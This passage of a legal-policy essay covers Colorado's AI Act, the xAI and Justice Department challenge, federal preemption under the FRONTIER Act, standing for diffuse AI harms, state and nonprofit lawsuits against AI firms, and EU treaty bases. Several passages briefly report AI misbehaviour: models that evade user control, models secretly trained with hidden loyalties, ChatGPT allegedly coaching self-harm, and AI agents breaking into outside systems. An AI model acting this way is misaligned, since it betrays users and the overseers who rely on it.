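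The Act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that were a substantial factor in decisions such as those about jobs, housing, loans and education. Developers and deployers (the businesses that use the systems) both had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, as *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) explains. Developers had to disclose how they had trained a system and what risks of discrimination it carried. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact and tell consumers when a system helped make an important decision about them. A bank using such a system for loan decisions would therefore have had to check for discrimination itself, without waiting for a complaint.

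The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex or age. It exempted systems used to widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

### xAI's four claims

xAI sued in federal court in Colorado on April 9, 2026. Its free-speech claim was that the Act would force it to retrain or constrain its chatbot, Grok, to match the state's views on fairness, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. It also called the disclosures compelled speech. NetChoice backed this argument, saying that every stage of AI development involves editorial judgement. That is more convincing for an essay by Grok than for a credit score, which a bank uses to make a decision rather than to tell anyone anything. The required disclosures were probably more vulnerable, since a developer had to assess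 its own system's risk of discrimination.

The dormant commerce clause claim concerned the Act's reach beyond Colorado. The law firm Baker Botts notes that xAI had no offices in the state. xAI said that complying could mean retraining its model for the whole country.

xAI claimed that terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "historical discrimination" were vague. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the Act, and Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* reports xAI's argument that the Act's "vagueness invites arbitrary enforcement". Colorado had a better answer than the drafter of the general-duty clause would have, because courts have decided discrimination cases for decades and the word "unlawful" tied the Act's definition to that body of law.

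The remaining claim was that the diversity exemption violated equal protection by letting companies treat people differently by race or sex without the justification the Constitution requires.

xAI also complained that the legislature had included no statement of purpose and no findings showing that algorithmic discrimination existed, as KUNC (2026), a Colorado radio station, reported. A drafter can easily avoid that criticism, and should, because a harm without visible victims needs a written record more than most.

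### The Justice Department's intervention

On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join xAI's side, the first time it had intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In its complaint, which relied only on equal protection, the department argued that the Act made companies liable for unintended disparities on the basis of "statistics alone", which would push them to adjust their models with race and sex in mind. When applicants compete for a limited number of jobs, an adjustment that helps one group disadvantages another. The department also challenged the diversity exemption.

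The argument about statistics could affect other laws on diffuse harms, since statistics may be the only evidence that such a harm exists. But the argument applies only when the government makes companies sort people by race or sex. It could apply to a law that required companies to equalise how much influence different racial groups lose to AI, but not to a cap on the share of insurance claims decided by one developer's models, because such a cap would not sort people.

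### The pause and the replacement

The case never reached a hearing on these claims. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines because the legislature might change the Act. Weiser agreed not to enforce the Act until the court ruled on a preliminary injunction request that xAI would file later. A magistrate judge approved the arrangement on April 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

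Colorado's House passed the replacement, SB 26-189, by 57 votes to 6 on May 9 (PPC Land, 2026), and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-risk systems that are a "substantial factor" in important decisions | Technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" such decisions |
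| Looking for discrimination | Reasonable care, risk management programmes and regular impact assessments | No risk management programme or impact assessment |
| Rights of the person affected | Notice, reasons, correction of data, and an appeal to a person where feasible | Notice, explanation, correction of data and human review |
| Records | Impact assessments and related records | Three years of records by deployers |

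Particle's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* describes the new law's individual rights and record-keeping duty. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the law also specifies that developers and deployers may be liable in discrimination lawsuits, and it voids contract terms that make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory acts.

Colorado's new law keeps the protections for individuals but drops most of those that addressed aggregate harm. A woman rejected by the bank can ask for an explanation and learn that her income was too low. That may be true, and a human reviewer may agree, but the six-point gap remains. The law doesn't require the bank to calculate that gap, although three years of its records would be enough to do so. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety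 and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The lawsuit does not fully explain the Act's withdrawal. Polis and the technology industry had wanted changes since he signed the Act in 2024. He published a proposal without bias audits in March 2026, before xAI sued. Even the bill's Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, later called the original law "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

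The lawsuit did lead to a pause in enforcement. A developer normally has to persuade a judge that it will probably win before getting a pause, but xAI got one by agreement. Legal risk can therefore stop a law even if no court has found it invalid. If another state passed Colorado's 2024 text, it would face the same four claims, with no ruling on any of them to guide it.

### Why an executive order cannot displace a state law

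Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly by specifying in a statute which ones it displaces. A court can also find implied preemption if a company cannot obey both the state and federal laws, if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose, or if federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for the states. Both express and implied preemption require federal law, such as a statute or a regulation that Congress authorised an agency to make.

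A president's wishes alone do not override state law. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply with an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners who had not been told of their right to contact their consulate. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not override Texas's rules, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president power to make that ruling binding on the states.

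President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, cannot override a state AI law. It tells the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge such laws in court, and it makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The task force needs a legal ground for each case, such as equal protection or the dormant commerce clause. The funding condition is open to challenge because Congress controls federal spending and the president cannot freely add his own conditions.

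The administration can still influence state legislatures without preempting their laws. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that HB 286, a frontier AI bill, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

The executive order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful outputs conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. On July 1, 2026, the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The proposed statement describes a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had repealed the 2024 Act by then.

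That is correct as a general statement about conflicts, but the FTC would still have to show a conflict. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's claim that federal drug labelling rules displaced state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. A policy statement does not bind courts or companies, and a bank can make its lending fairer without deceiving anyone. The theory is even weaker against most laws on structural harms. A requirement to count automated insurance decisions, or to have a person review them, does not make a model produce a false statement.

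### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Congress has the power that the president and the FTC lack, but has not used it against state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, nevertheless sees persistent pressure to centralise authority over AI. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state rules for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its "sweeping preemption".

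On July 23 the same two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, and incident reporting. The ban would have no end date, unlike the suspension in the June draft.

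The word "new" could be read to exempt laws that states have already passed, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the ban is aimed at statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three were already law when she and Obernolte introduced the bill.

The ban would probably be constitutional. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalising sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and businesses but may not give orders to state legislatures. Section 9(b) is worded as an order to states, but the Court also said that similar wording in an airline law was acceptable because it gave airlines a right to operate without certain state rules. A court could read section 9(b) as giving developers such a right, alongside the bill's federal duties.

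### Whether the bill would block laws on structural harms

The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state statutes do, so it imposes no duties concerning structural harms. It would also leave states mostly free to address them, because two of the three areas in section 9(b) are tied to catastrophic risk. A state law about dependence on one developer, for example, would fall outside those two areas because it does not concern mass casualties.

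The third area is less carefully limited, because it covers the reporting of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" whether or not they are linked to a catastrophe. If a state required developers to report whenever they found that someone had secretly trained a model to favour one company's permit applications, a developer could call the secret training a security incident and argue that section 9(b) blocks the requirement.

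Audits raise a subtler problem. The bill lists a model that evades its user's control as one route to catastrophic risk. An audit that tests for hidden loyalties might reveal such a model, so a developer could argue that the test relates to catastrophic risk even if the legislature meant only to address corruption.

| Possible state rule | Likely effect of section 9(b) as introduced |
|---|---|
| Limit on the insurance claims one developer's models may decide | Survives, since it requires no disclosure, audit or incident report |
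| Insurers' yearly counts of automated decisions | Survives, since the counts do not concern catastrophic risk |
| Human review of dismissals and benefits decisions | Survives, since it regulates how employers and agencies use AI |
| Ban on hidden loyalties in models the state buys | Survives, since the bill protects state procurement rules |
| Outside audits for hidden loyalties in all models | Uncertain |
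| Developers' reports of hidden loyalties | At risk |
| Structural harms added to SB 53's safety frameworks | At risk, because section 9(b) targets the framework duty itself |

The last row is another reason to put structural harms in separate sections or a separate statute rather than widen the definition of catastrophic risk.

The bill expressly preserves several kinds of state law, including general laws that do not target AI developers and rules on how businesses and individuals use AI. But it preserves the rules on use only if the state imposes no substantive obligations on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release. The bill also defines "developer" broadly, to include any entity that builds or owns an AI model for its own use, unless it is solely a deployer. An insurer that trained its own claims model could therefore count as a developer.

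That condition only limits what the bill expressly protects. It does not ban every state rule about training or release, because a law outside the three areas does not need protection. Developers could still argue that Congress had implicitly reserved the whole subject, but that argument would be hard to make when the bill's sponsors had listed the areas they wanted to displace and left much else to the states.

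### The proposal for a federal floor

On November 19 Trahan published a new summary describing changes that would make section 9(b) a "floor", preempting state laws that protect people less than the federal law but leaving more protective ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. It also reports that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. By November 29 the full text had not appeared.

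A federal floor would remove most of the remaining danger to state laws on structural harms, because those laws would add protection that the federal law lacks. Disputes could still arise when a state offers more protection in one respect and less in another. For example, if a state replaced yearly safety audits with detailed reports on market dependence, a court would have no obvious way to decide whether the change protected people more.

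The November elections made a floor more likely but did not guarantee one. Democrats won majorities in both houses of the Congress that meets in January 2027, when any bill that has not passed must be reintroduced. Representative Ted Lieu, an incoming member of the House Democratic leadership, has said he would reject federal standards that act as a ceiling and is drafting a bill that sets a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But Democrats will have only 56 of the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate on most bills, and Trump could veto a bill that leaves stricter state rules in place. Preemption will therefore still require a bipartisan compromise, as Jung (2026) warned in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

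### One national rule or many state rules

Supporters of a single national rule say that AI companies sell the same products everywhere and cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. He says that conflicting rules burden small businesses most and may make some services leave a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Polis and Weiser, both Democrats, also warned that a patchwork of state rules would make it harder to build a strong technology sector.

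CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also doesn't show the effect of displacing only the three kinds of law in section 9(b).

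Supporters of state action say states have acted because Congress has not. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, calls states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments can show Congress what works. He and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the June draft's three-year suspension, and he told the same panel as Schruers that "three years is a lifetime in AI". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, accepts that a national law could bring consistency. He wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve any remaining direct conflicts.

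The argument for one national rule is strongest when Congress has written one. The FRONTIER Act contains no rule on structural harms, so preempting state laws on them would create uniformity only by leaving the country with no rules on those harms. Fiefia's position also poses a problem for those who want states to take the lead, because he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and a company's growing power over the national economy crosses state lines too. His reasoning supports state rules about a resident's dismissal or insurance claim better than it supports state limits on how much computing capacity one company may own.

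## Deciding who can enforce a law against a harm spread over everyone

A state law that survives preemption achieves little unless somebody can take violators to court. Private plaintiffs usually have to show that they were injured themselves, and a diffuse harm, which affects many people slightly, may not injure anyone in a way that a court will recognise. The drafter therefore has to decide who may sue and what they must prove.

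### Why private suits struggle in federal court

Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, a requirement that the Supreme Court derives from the Constitution's limits on judicial power. The plaintiff must have a concrete and particular injury that has happened or is imminent, trace it to the defendant, and show that a court could probably remedy it.

In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), environmental groups challenged a rule that exempted federal projects abroad from having to consult wildlife officials. They sued under the Endangered Species Act, which let "any person" sue over violations. Two of their members had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka, where such projects threatened crocodiles, elephants and leopards, and hoped to go back some day. The Supreme Court held that a vague hope of returning did not make an injury imminent. It added that Congress could not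 give everybody standing just by writing "any person", because the interest all citizens share in seeing the government obey the law is not a personal injury.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied similar reasoning to a private company. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report flagged him as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. He sued TransUnion, which had produced the report, for himself and 8,184 others with similar alerts. The Court ruled 5–4 that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses could sue over the accuracy of their files. Congress had given consumers a right to sue, but the Court held that the other 6,332 had not been harmed, because no business had seen their alerts. Congress may let people sue over real harms that the law used to ignore, but it can't turn something harmless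 into an injury by passing a law. To decide whether an injury is real, judges ask whether it closely resembles a harm that American courts have long recognised, such as damage to reputation.

Suppose a legislature amended the general-duty clause to let any resident sue. In federal court, a user who lost $40 to the faulty tax chatbot would have an injury, even if many others lost the same amount, and a class action could combine their claims. A homeowner who objects that people no longer control the insurance industry probably would not have an injury. The closest harm that courts already recognise is vote dilution, in which a state draws electoral districts that make some votes count for less. But vote dilution claims rest on a constitutional right to an equal vote, and there is no comparable right to an equal say over insurance claims.

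Tamlyn Hunt, who has a law degree, has already sued over a risk that everyone shares. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Hunt asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted certain safety measures. Hunt had first sought a state law, and warned in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that waiting might leave it too late to act. The judge dismissed the suit. The court cited rulings that neither broad concerns nor expertise gives a plaintiff standing, among other authorities. If a plaintiff waits until an injury is imminent, a slow harm may already be hard to reverse.

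Eight parents who sued Google in December 2026 took a more conventional route by suing on behalf of 11 particular children. They want a federal court in Texas to make the company remove its Gemini AI from its education products, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Faces Federal Lawsuit as US Parents Seek Gemini AI's Removal*. Harm to children's learning could be diffuse, but the parents still have to show that these children have suffered an injury or soon will.

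A drafter can write private rights that people can enforce in federal court. A worker who loses a job without the review required by the human-decision clause has a concrete injury, and the Supreme Court relaxes parts of the standing test for people denied a procedure that protects their own concrete interests. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court also let voters sue for information about a lobbying group's political spending. A homeowner choosing a policy might similarly sue an insurer that failed to publish its yearly automation figures, though after *TransUnion* she should be ready to explain how she would have used them.

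### Governments and state courts

States can sometimes sue in federal court over harms that nearly everybody shares. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. It did so even though American transport produced only about 6 percent of the world's carbon dioxide and regulation would have slowed climate change only slightly. Massachusetts was losing coastal land it owned to the rising sea, and Congress had provided a right to challenge the refusal. Five justices said that states deserve "special solicitude" when courts decide standing.

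The phrase "special solicitude" may not help another state much. Massachusetts still had to show damage to its own land. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court held that two states had no standing to challenge federal immigration priorities, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that lower courts should stop relying on special solicitude.

A state has firmer authority when it sues a company on its residents' behalf. Under *Alfred L. Snapp v. Puerto Rico* (1982), it may sue to protect its population's health and economic well-being if the harm affects a substantial part of that population. The breadth of a diffuse harm can therefore help the state's case, even though it is awkward for a private plaintiff.

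Governments rarely need these theories to enforce their own statutes, because breaking a government's law counts as an injury to that government. An attorney general or agency can sue even if the breach hurt no particular person, but this does not give a government standing for every purpose. *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss* (2026) records that a federal judge dismissed the United States' attempt to stop Hawaii from suing fossil-fuel companies, after Hawaii argued that the United States lacked standing.

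Only the state attorney general can sue under California's SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. This avoids most disputes about standing, but it makes enforcement depend on one official's budget and politics. A federal law enforced the same way would be weakest against power concentration inside the federal government, because the president can dismiss the US attorney general.

A drafter can reduce this dependence by giving several officials the power to sue. California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices, lets the attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys bring cases. Congress can also let private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that private people have standing to bring such suits over fraud, though some justices have since questioned whether the arrangement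 is constitutional.

State courts don't have to follow the federal standing rules. North Carolina's Supreme Court held in 2021 that the state's legislature can authorise suits by people with no injury in the federal sense. Texas courts apply a test much like the federal one. California has no general rule identical to the federal test, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property to sue under its Unfair Competition Law. If a developer moves a case to federal court and the plaintiff lacks standing there, the judge normally has to send it back to state court.

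### Punishing a breach instead of a harm

Even an attorney general with clear authority to sue may be unable to prove who caused a diffuse harm. Under the general-duty clause, the state would have to show how power would be distributed if one developer had never released its model. Traffic law avoids a similar problem by fining drivers who speed past a school even if nobody was crossing the road.

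The earlier limit on automated insurance decisions could work in the same way:

> A developer that exceeds the limit owes a civil penalty of up to $500 for each decision above it. The attorney general need not prove that any decision was wrong or harmed anyone.

If the limit is 60,000 decisions and a developer's models make 70,000, the penalty could reach $5 million (10,000 × $500). The state would have to prove the count and, if the law requires it, that the developer knew the count, but not that homeowners had lost influence.

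The legislature makes the causal judgement once, when it decides that too much dependence on one developer is dangerous. If the statute punished the harm itself, the attorney general would have to prove causation in every case.

This approach will punish some harmless breaches and miss some dangerous conduct. A developer that stays just below the limit in every industry would owe nothing, even if it became enormously powerful. The penalties also have to bear some relation to the seriousness of the breach, because the Constitution forbids excessive fines. Private plaintiffs in federal court would still have to show a concrete injury in addition to a breach, as *TransUnion* requires.

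Consumer-protection laws already penalize each violation separately. In New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations, which at $5,000 each came to $375 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

### Florida's request for outside oversight

Florida has used a law of this kind against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, accuses them of unfair and deceptive trade practices, including advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable. Under Florida law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment, and each wilful violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The state also alleges negligence, defective design and public nuisance, which is a wrong against the health, safety or comfort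 of the public.

Florida's complaint refers to identifiable injuries, including suicides and mass shootings, and also alleges a diffuse harm by claiming that ChatGPT has weakened its users' critical thinking. Florida could fail to prove the effect on thinking and still win its claim about the advertising. The 2025 shooting at Florida State University prompted the state's investigation, but OpenAI has denied that its products were connected to the shooting.

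OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that a claim about children's data depended on federal law. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

On September 28 Florida asked the state court to bar OpenAI, while the case continues, from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Florida argues it need not prove the usual irreparable harm, because the statute expressly authorises injunctions. If the court agrees, other states with similar statutes could find it easier to act against slow harms.

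The proposed remedy, though, goes well beyond correcting misleading advertising. A judge who finds that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety can order it to change its claims or add warnings, but that finding alone does not justify supervising its research. The statute also limits an injunction's effect to Florida, as Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* points out, and OpenAI is based in California. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

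### The eight states' suits

Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14, 2026. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that they rely on consumer-protection laws and public nuisance. Their main allegations concern identifiable injuries, such as ChatGPT coaching users to harm themselves. Some allegations also concern diffuse effects, including weaker critical thinking, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

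The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), they also want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. A judge would have trouble turning this last demand into an order, because an injunction has to describe the required conduct clearly enough for a court to punish disobedience, and people disagree about "human values" at least as much as about "disempowerment". A requirement to pass specified tests before training continues would be easier to enforce.

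No court appears to have ruled on the merits of these cases by early December. Even if the states win, the rulings may barely address structural harms, because the courts can decide the consumer claims based on OpenAI's marketing and ChatGPT's design.

### The nonprofits' suit in San Francisco

The broadest request came on November 12, when Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a California state court to stop the companies from building or deploying systems more capable than their current best, and to bar AI systems from directing AI research autonomously, according to Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*.

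The nonprofits' only claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs sue over violations of other laws, in this case public nuisance. In California, a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, so the doctrine suits widespread harm. But private plaintiffs who sue directly for public nuisance need a special injury of their own, which may explain why the nonprofits chose the Unfair Competition Law.

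The advocacy groups suing AI companies say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with threats from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. That could give them standing in California. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that a medical association could rely on staff time it had spent helping doctors respond to an insurer's policy, provided the work served its mission and was not just preparation for the lawsuit. The argument would be much weaker in federal court, because in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) the U.S. Supreme Court said that an organisation cannot create standing through its own spending.

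The nonprofits point to past incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, but they mainly want to prevent a future catastrophe that could affect everyone. Their press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, also quotes Phil Aroneanu of the Irreplaceable Education Fund objecting that "a handful of billionaire" executives control AI's future. He is objecting to concentrated power, but the nuisance claim is about danger to health, safety and property, so winning it would not establish a right to a share of control over AI.

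Courts disagree about how far nuisance law can reach. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for cleaning up lead paint because they had promoted it for homes while knowing it was dangerous. The state did not have to show which company's paint was in which house. That precedent could help when several developers contribute to one harm, and the nonprofits quote AI executives' warnings to show that the companies know the risks. But the lead paint was already in the houses, whereas much of the harm alleged here has not happened. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court, by contrast, threw out a $465 million opioid award against Johnson & Johnson and refused to extend nuisance law to the marketing of lawful products.

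A California judge may also decline to decide an unfair-competition case that would require complex economic policy choices, and halting frontier AI development would surely require such choices. The court appears not to have ruled in the case by early December.

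## Finding a legal basis in the EU treaties

The EU may act only where its member states have empowered it in the treaties, a principle called conferral. Every EU law therefore needs a legal basis, which is a treaty article that authorises it. The Treaty on European Union (TEU) contains the EU's values and basic rules, and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) contains most of its specific powers. A member state's government that thinks a law has no legal basis can ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg to annul it, and companies can usually raise the same objection through national courts.

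The US Congress, like the EU, has only listed powers, but the Constitution gives it a power over interstate commerce that is broad enough to support most of the clauses. The EU has no equally broad power, and no treaty article mentions concentrated private power or people's loss of influence, so a drafter has to rely on an article written for another purpose.

### What Article 114 allows

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods, services, people and capital can move freely in its internal market. Governments vote on such laws by qualified majority (15 of the 27 states, with 65 percent of the EU's population), so no single government can block one.

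The leading case on the limits of this power is *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), usually known as *Tobacco Advertising*. In 1998 the EU had banned almost all tobacco advertising, arguing that different national rules obstructed trade. The Court of Justice accepted that a ban in newspapers and magazines could help trade, because publishers sell them across borders. But the directive also banned advertising on posters, in cinemas, and on parasols and ashtrays in cafés, which did not help trade. The Court annulled the whole directive. It held that a law under this article must genuinely aim to improve the internal market, and that differences between national laws plus an abstract risk of obstacles are not enough to justify one. The EU then passed a narrower ban on tobacco advertising in the press, on the radio and online, which the Court upheld in 2006.

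In *Vodafone* (2010), phone companies challenged an EU cap on charges for calls made abroad. Customers had been paying an average of €1.15 a minute, more than five times the cost of providing the wholesale service. The Court upheld the cap even though the EU plainly wanted to protect consumers. National regulators could not control what foreign networks charged, and governments would probably have introduced conflicting price caps. The Court said that once a law meets the conditions for using the internal market power, consumer protection may be a decisive factor in what the law requires.

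A law's market purpose has to be real, but it need not be the reason most people care about the law. The Court has even upheld EU-wide bans on snus (tobacco placed under the lip) and menthol cigarettes, because national rules on these products differed or were likely to differ.

Stephen Weatherill, a scholar of EU law, argued in *The Limits of Legislative Harmonization Ten Years after Tobacco Advertising* (2011) that the Court's judgments had become a "drafting guide". Legislators know which market problems to describe in a law's recitals (the reasons printed before its articles), and the Court rarely looks much further. The AI Act's recitals warn that conflicting national rules could fragment the market for AI. *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* (2025) presents the Act as part of a shift from opening a common market to building a "common regulated market" that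 includes public interests such as fundamental rights. This describes the Act well, but legislators still have to show a problem for trade when they propose a new law.

For a slow harm, that problem may not exist yet. If France let one developer's models decide at most 30 percent of home insurance claims, Italy allowed 50 percent and Germany banned automated decisions, the EU could easily justify a common rule. If no country has legislated, the EU can still act to prevent future obstacles to trade, but only if those obstacles are likely. Its power to deal with a structural harm may therefore depend on national parliaments worrying about it first.

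### Subsidiarity, proportionality and the unanimity route

Even with a legal basis, an EU law must comply with two principles in Article 5 TEU. Under subsidiarity, the EU should act in areas it shares with member states only if they cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the EU can do it better. Under proportionality, the law must not go further than its aim requires.

Subsidiarity should cause few problems for a rule about developers who sell the same models in 27 countries, but it is harder to satisfy for a rule about how a city council decides benefits claims. The Court has never annulled an EU law for breaching subsidiarity, so objections from national parliaments matter more. If parliaments with a third of the available votes object to a proposal within eight weeks, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, must review it. In 2012, enough of them objected to a proposal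 on the right to strike, and the Commission withdrew it, though it denied that the proposal breached subsidiarity.

Proportionality leaves legislators considerable discretion on economic questions, since the Court usually asks only whether a measure is manifestly inappropriate. In *Vodafone* it accepted a cap on retail as well as wholesale prices, because phone companies might not have passed the wholesale savings on to customers.

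Article 352 TFEU offers another route. It lets the EU adopt measures needed to achieve a treaty objective when the treaties give no specific power to do so, provided that every government in the Council agrees and the European Parliament consents. Germany's government can agree only after its parliament has passed a law allowing it to. Article 352 also cannot be used to harmonise national laws where the treaties forbid it. Under a declaration attached to the treaties, a measure based on the article may not pursue only the EU's general aim of promoting peace, its values and its peoples' well-being. Democracy is one of those values, so a law that only protected democracy would be difficult to justify even if all 27 governments supported it.

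### How far a market power can protect democracy

The European Media Freedom Act of 2024 is the clearest test of whether the EU can use Article 114 to protect democracy. It protects journalists' sources and editorial independence, and sets rules for public broadcasters, state advertising and media ownership. Hungary asked the Court of Justice to annul it in July 2024 (case C-486/24). According to Liberties' *Third Party Observations to the Case C-486/24* (2026), Hungary argued that the regulation "does not actually govern the economic aspects" of media services and that its true aim is to promote democracy and the rule of law. Hungary also objected on grounds of subsidiarity, proportionality, legal certainty and fundamental rights.

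Liberties, a network of civil-liberties groups that wrote its paper with academics, replies that political interference distorts the media market. Some companies have left countries where governments interfered, and independent outlets cannot compete fairly with rivals that depend on state advertising. The group cites a background analysis for the European Parliament by Mark Cole and Christina Etteldorf to argue that the EU can regulate the market side of the media even where it overlaps with culture. The Council's lawyers took a similar but more cautious view. According to Agence Europe's *Legal basis of Media Freedom Act is appropriate*, they accepted Article 114 provided that the text explained how provisions such as those on public media and media mergers would improve the market.

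The argument from competition is convincing for state advertising, because a government that buys advertisements only from friendly newspapers is subsidising them against their competitors. It is weaker for protecting journalists' sources, which has less to do with trade. The Court could therefore uphold parts of the regulation and annul others.

The Court may never decide the case. It was still pending in January 2026, and Viktor Orbán, whose government brought it, lost power in April. IPI, a press-freedom organisation, considers Hungary's new media law consistent with key parts of the Media Freedom Act. In November the new government withdrew two other Orbán-era cases, on military aid to Ukraine, according to Világgazdaság's *Kiderült* (2026), which cites Russian news agencies. C-486/24 still appeared to be pending in early December.

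The EU has also relied on its internal market powers to legislate on elections. A 2024 regulation requires labels on political advertisements, limits the use of personal data to target them and bars most foreign sponsors in the three months before a vote. It does not regulate the advertisements' content. The regulation is based on Article 114 and on the EU's power over data protection in Article 16 TFEU. The EU justified using Article 114 by arguing that advertising companies faced different rules in each country.

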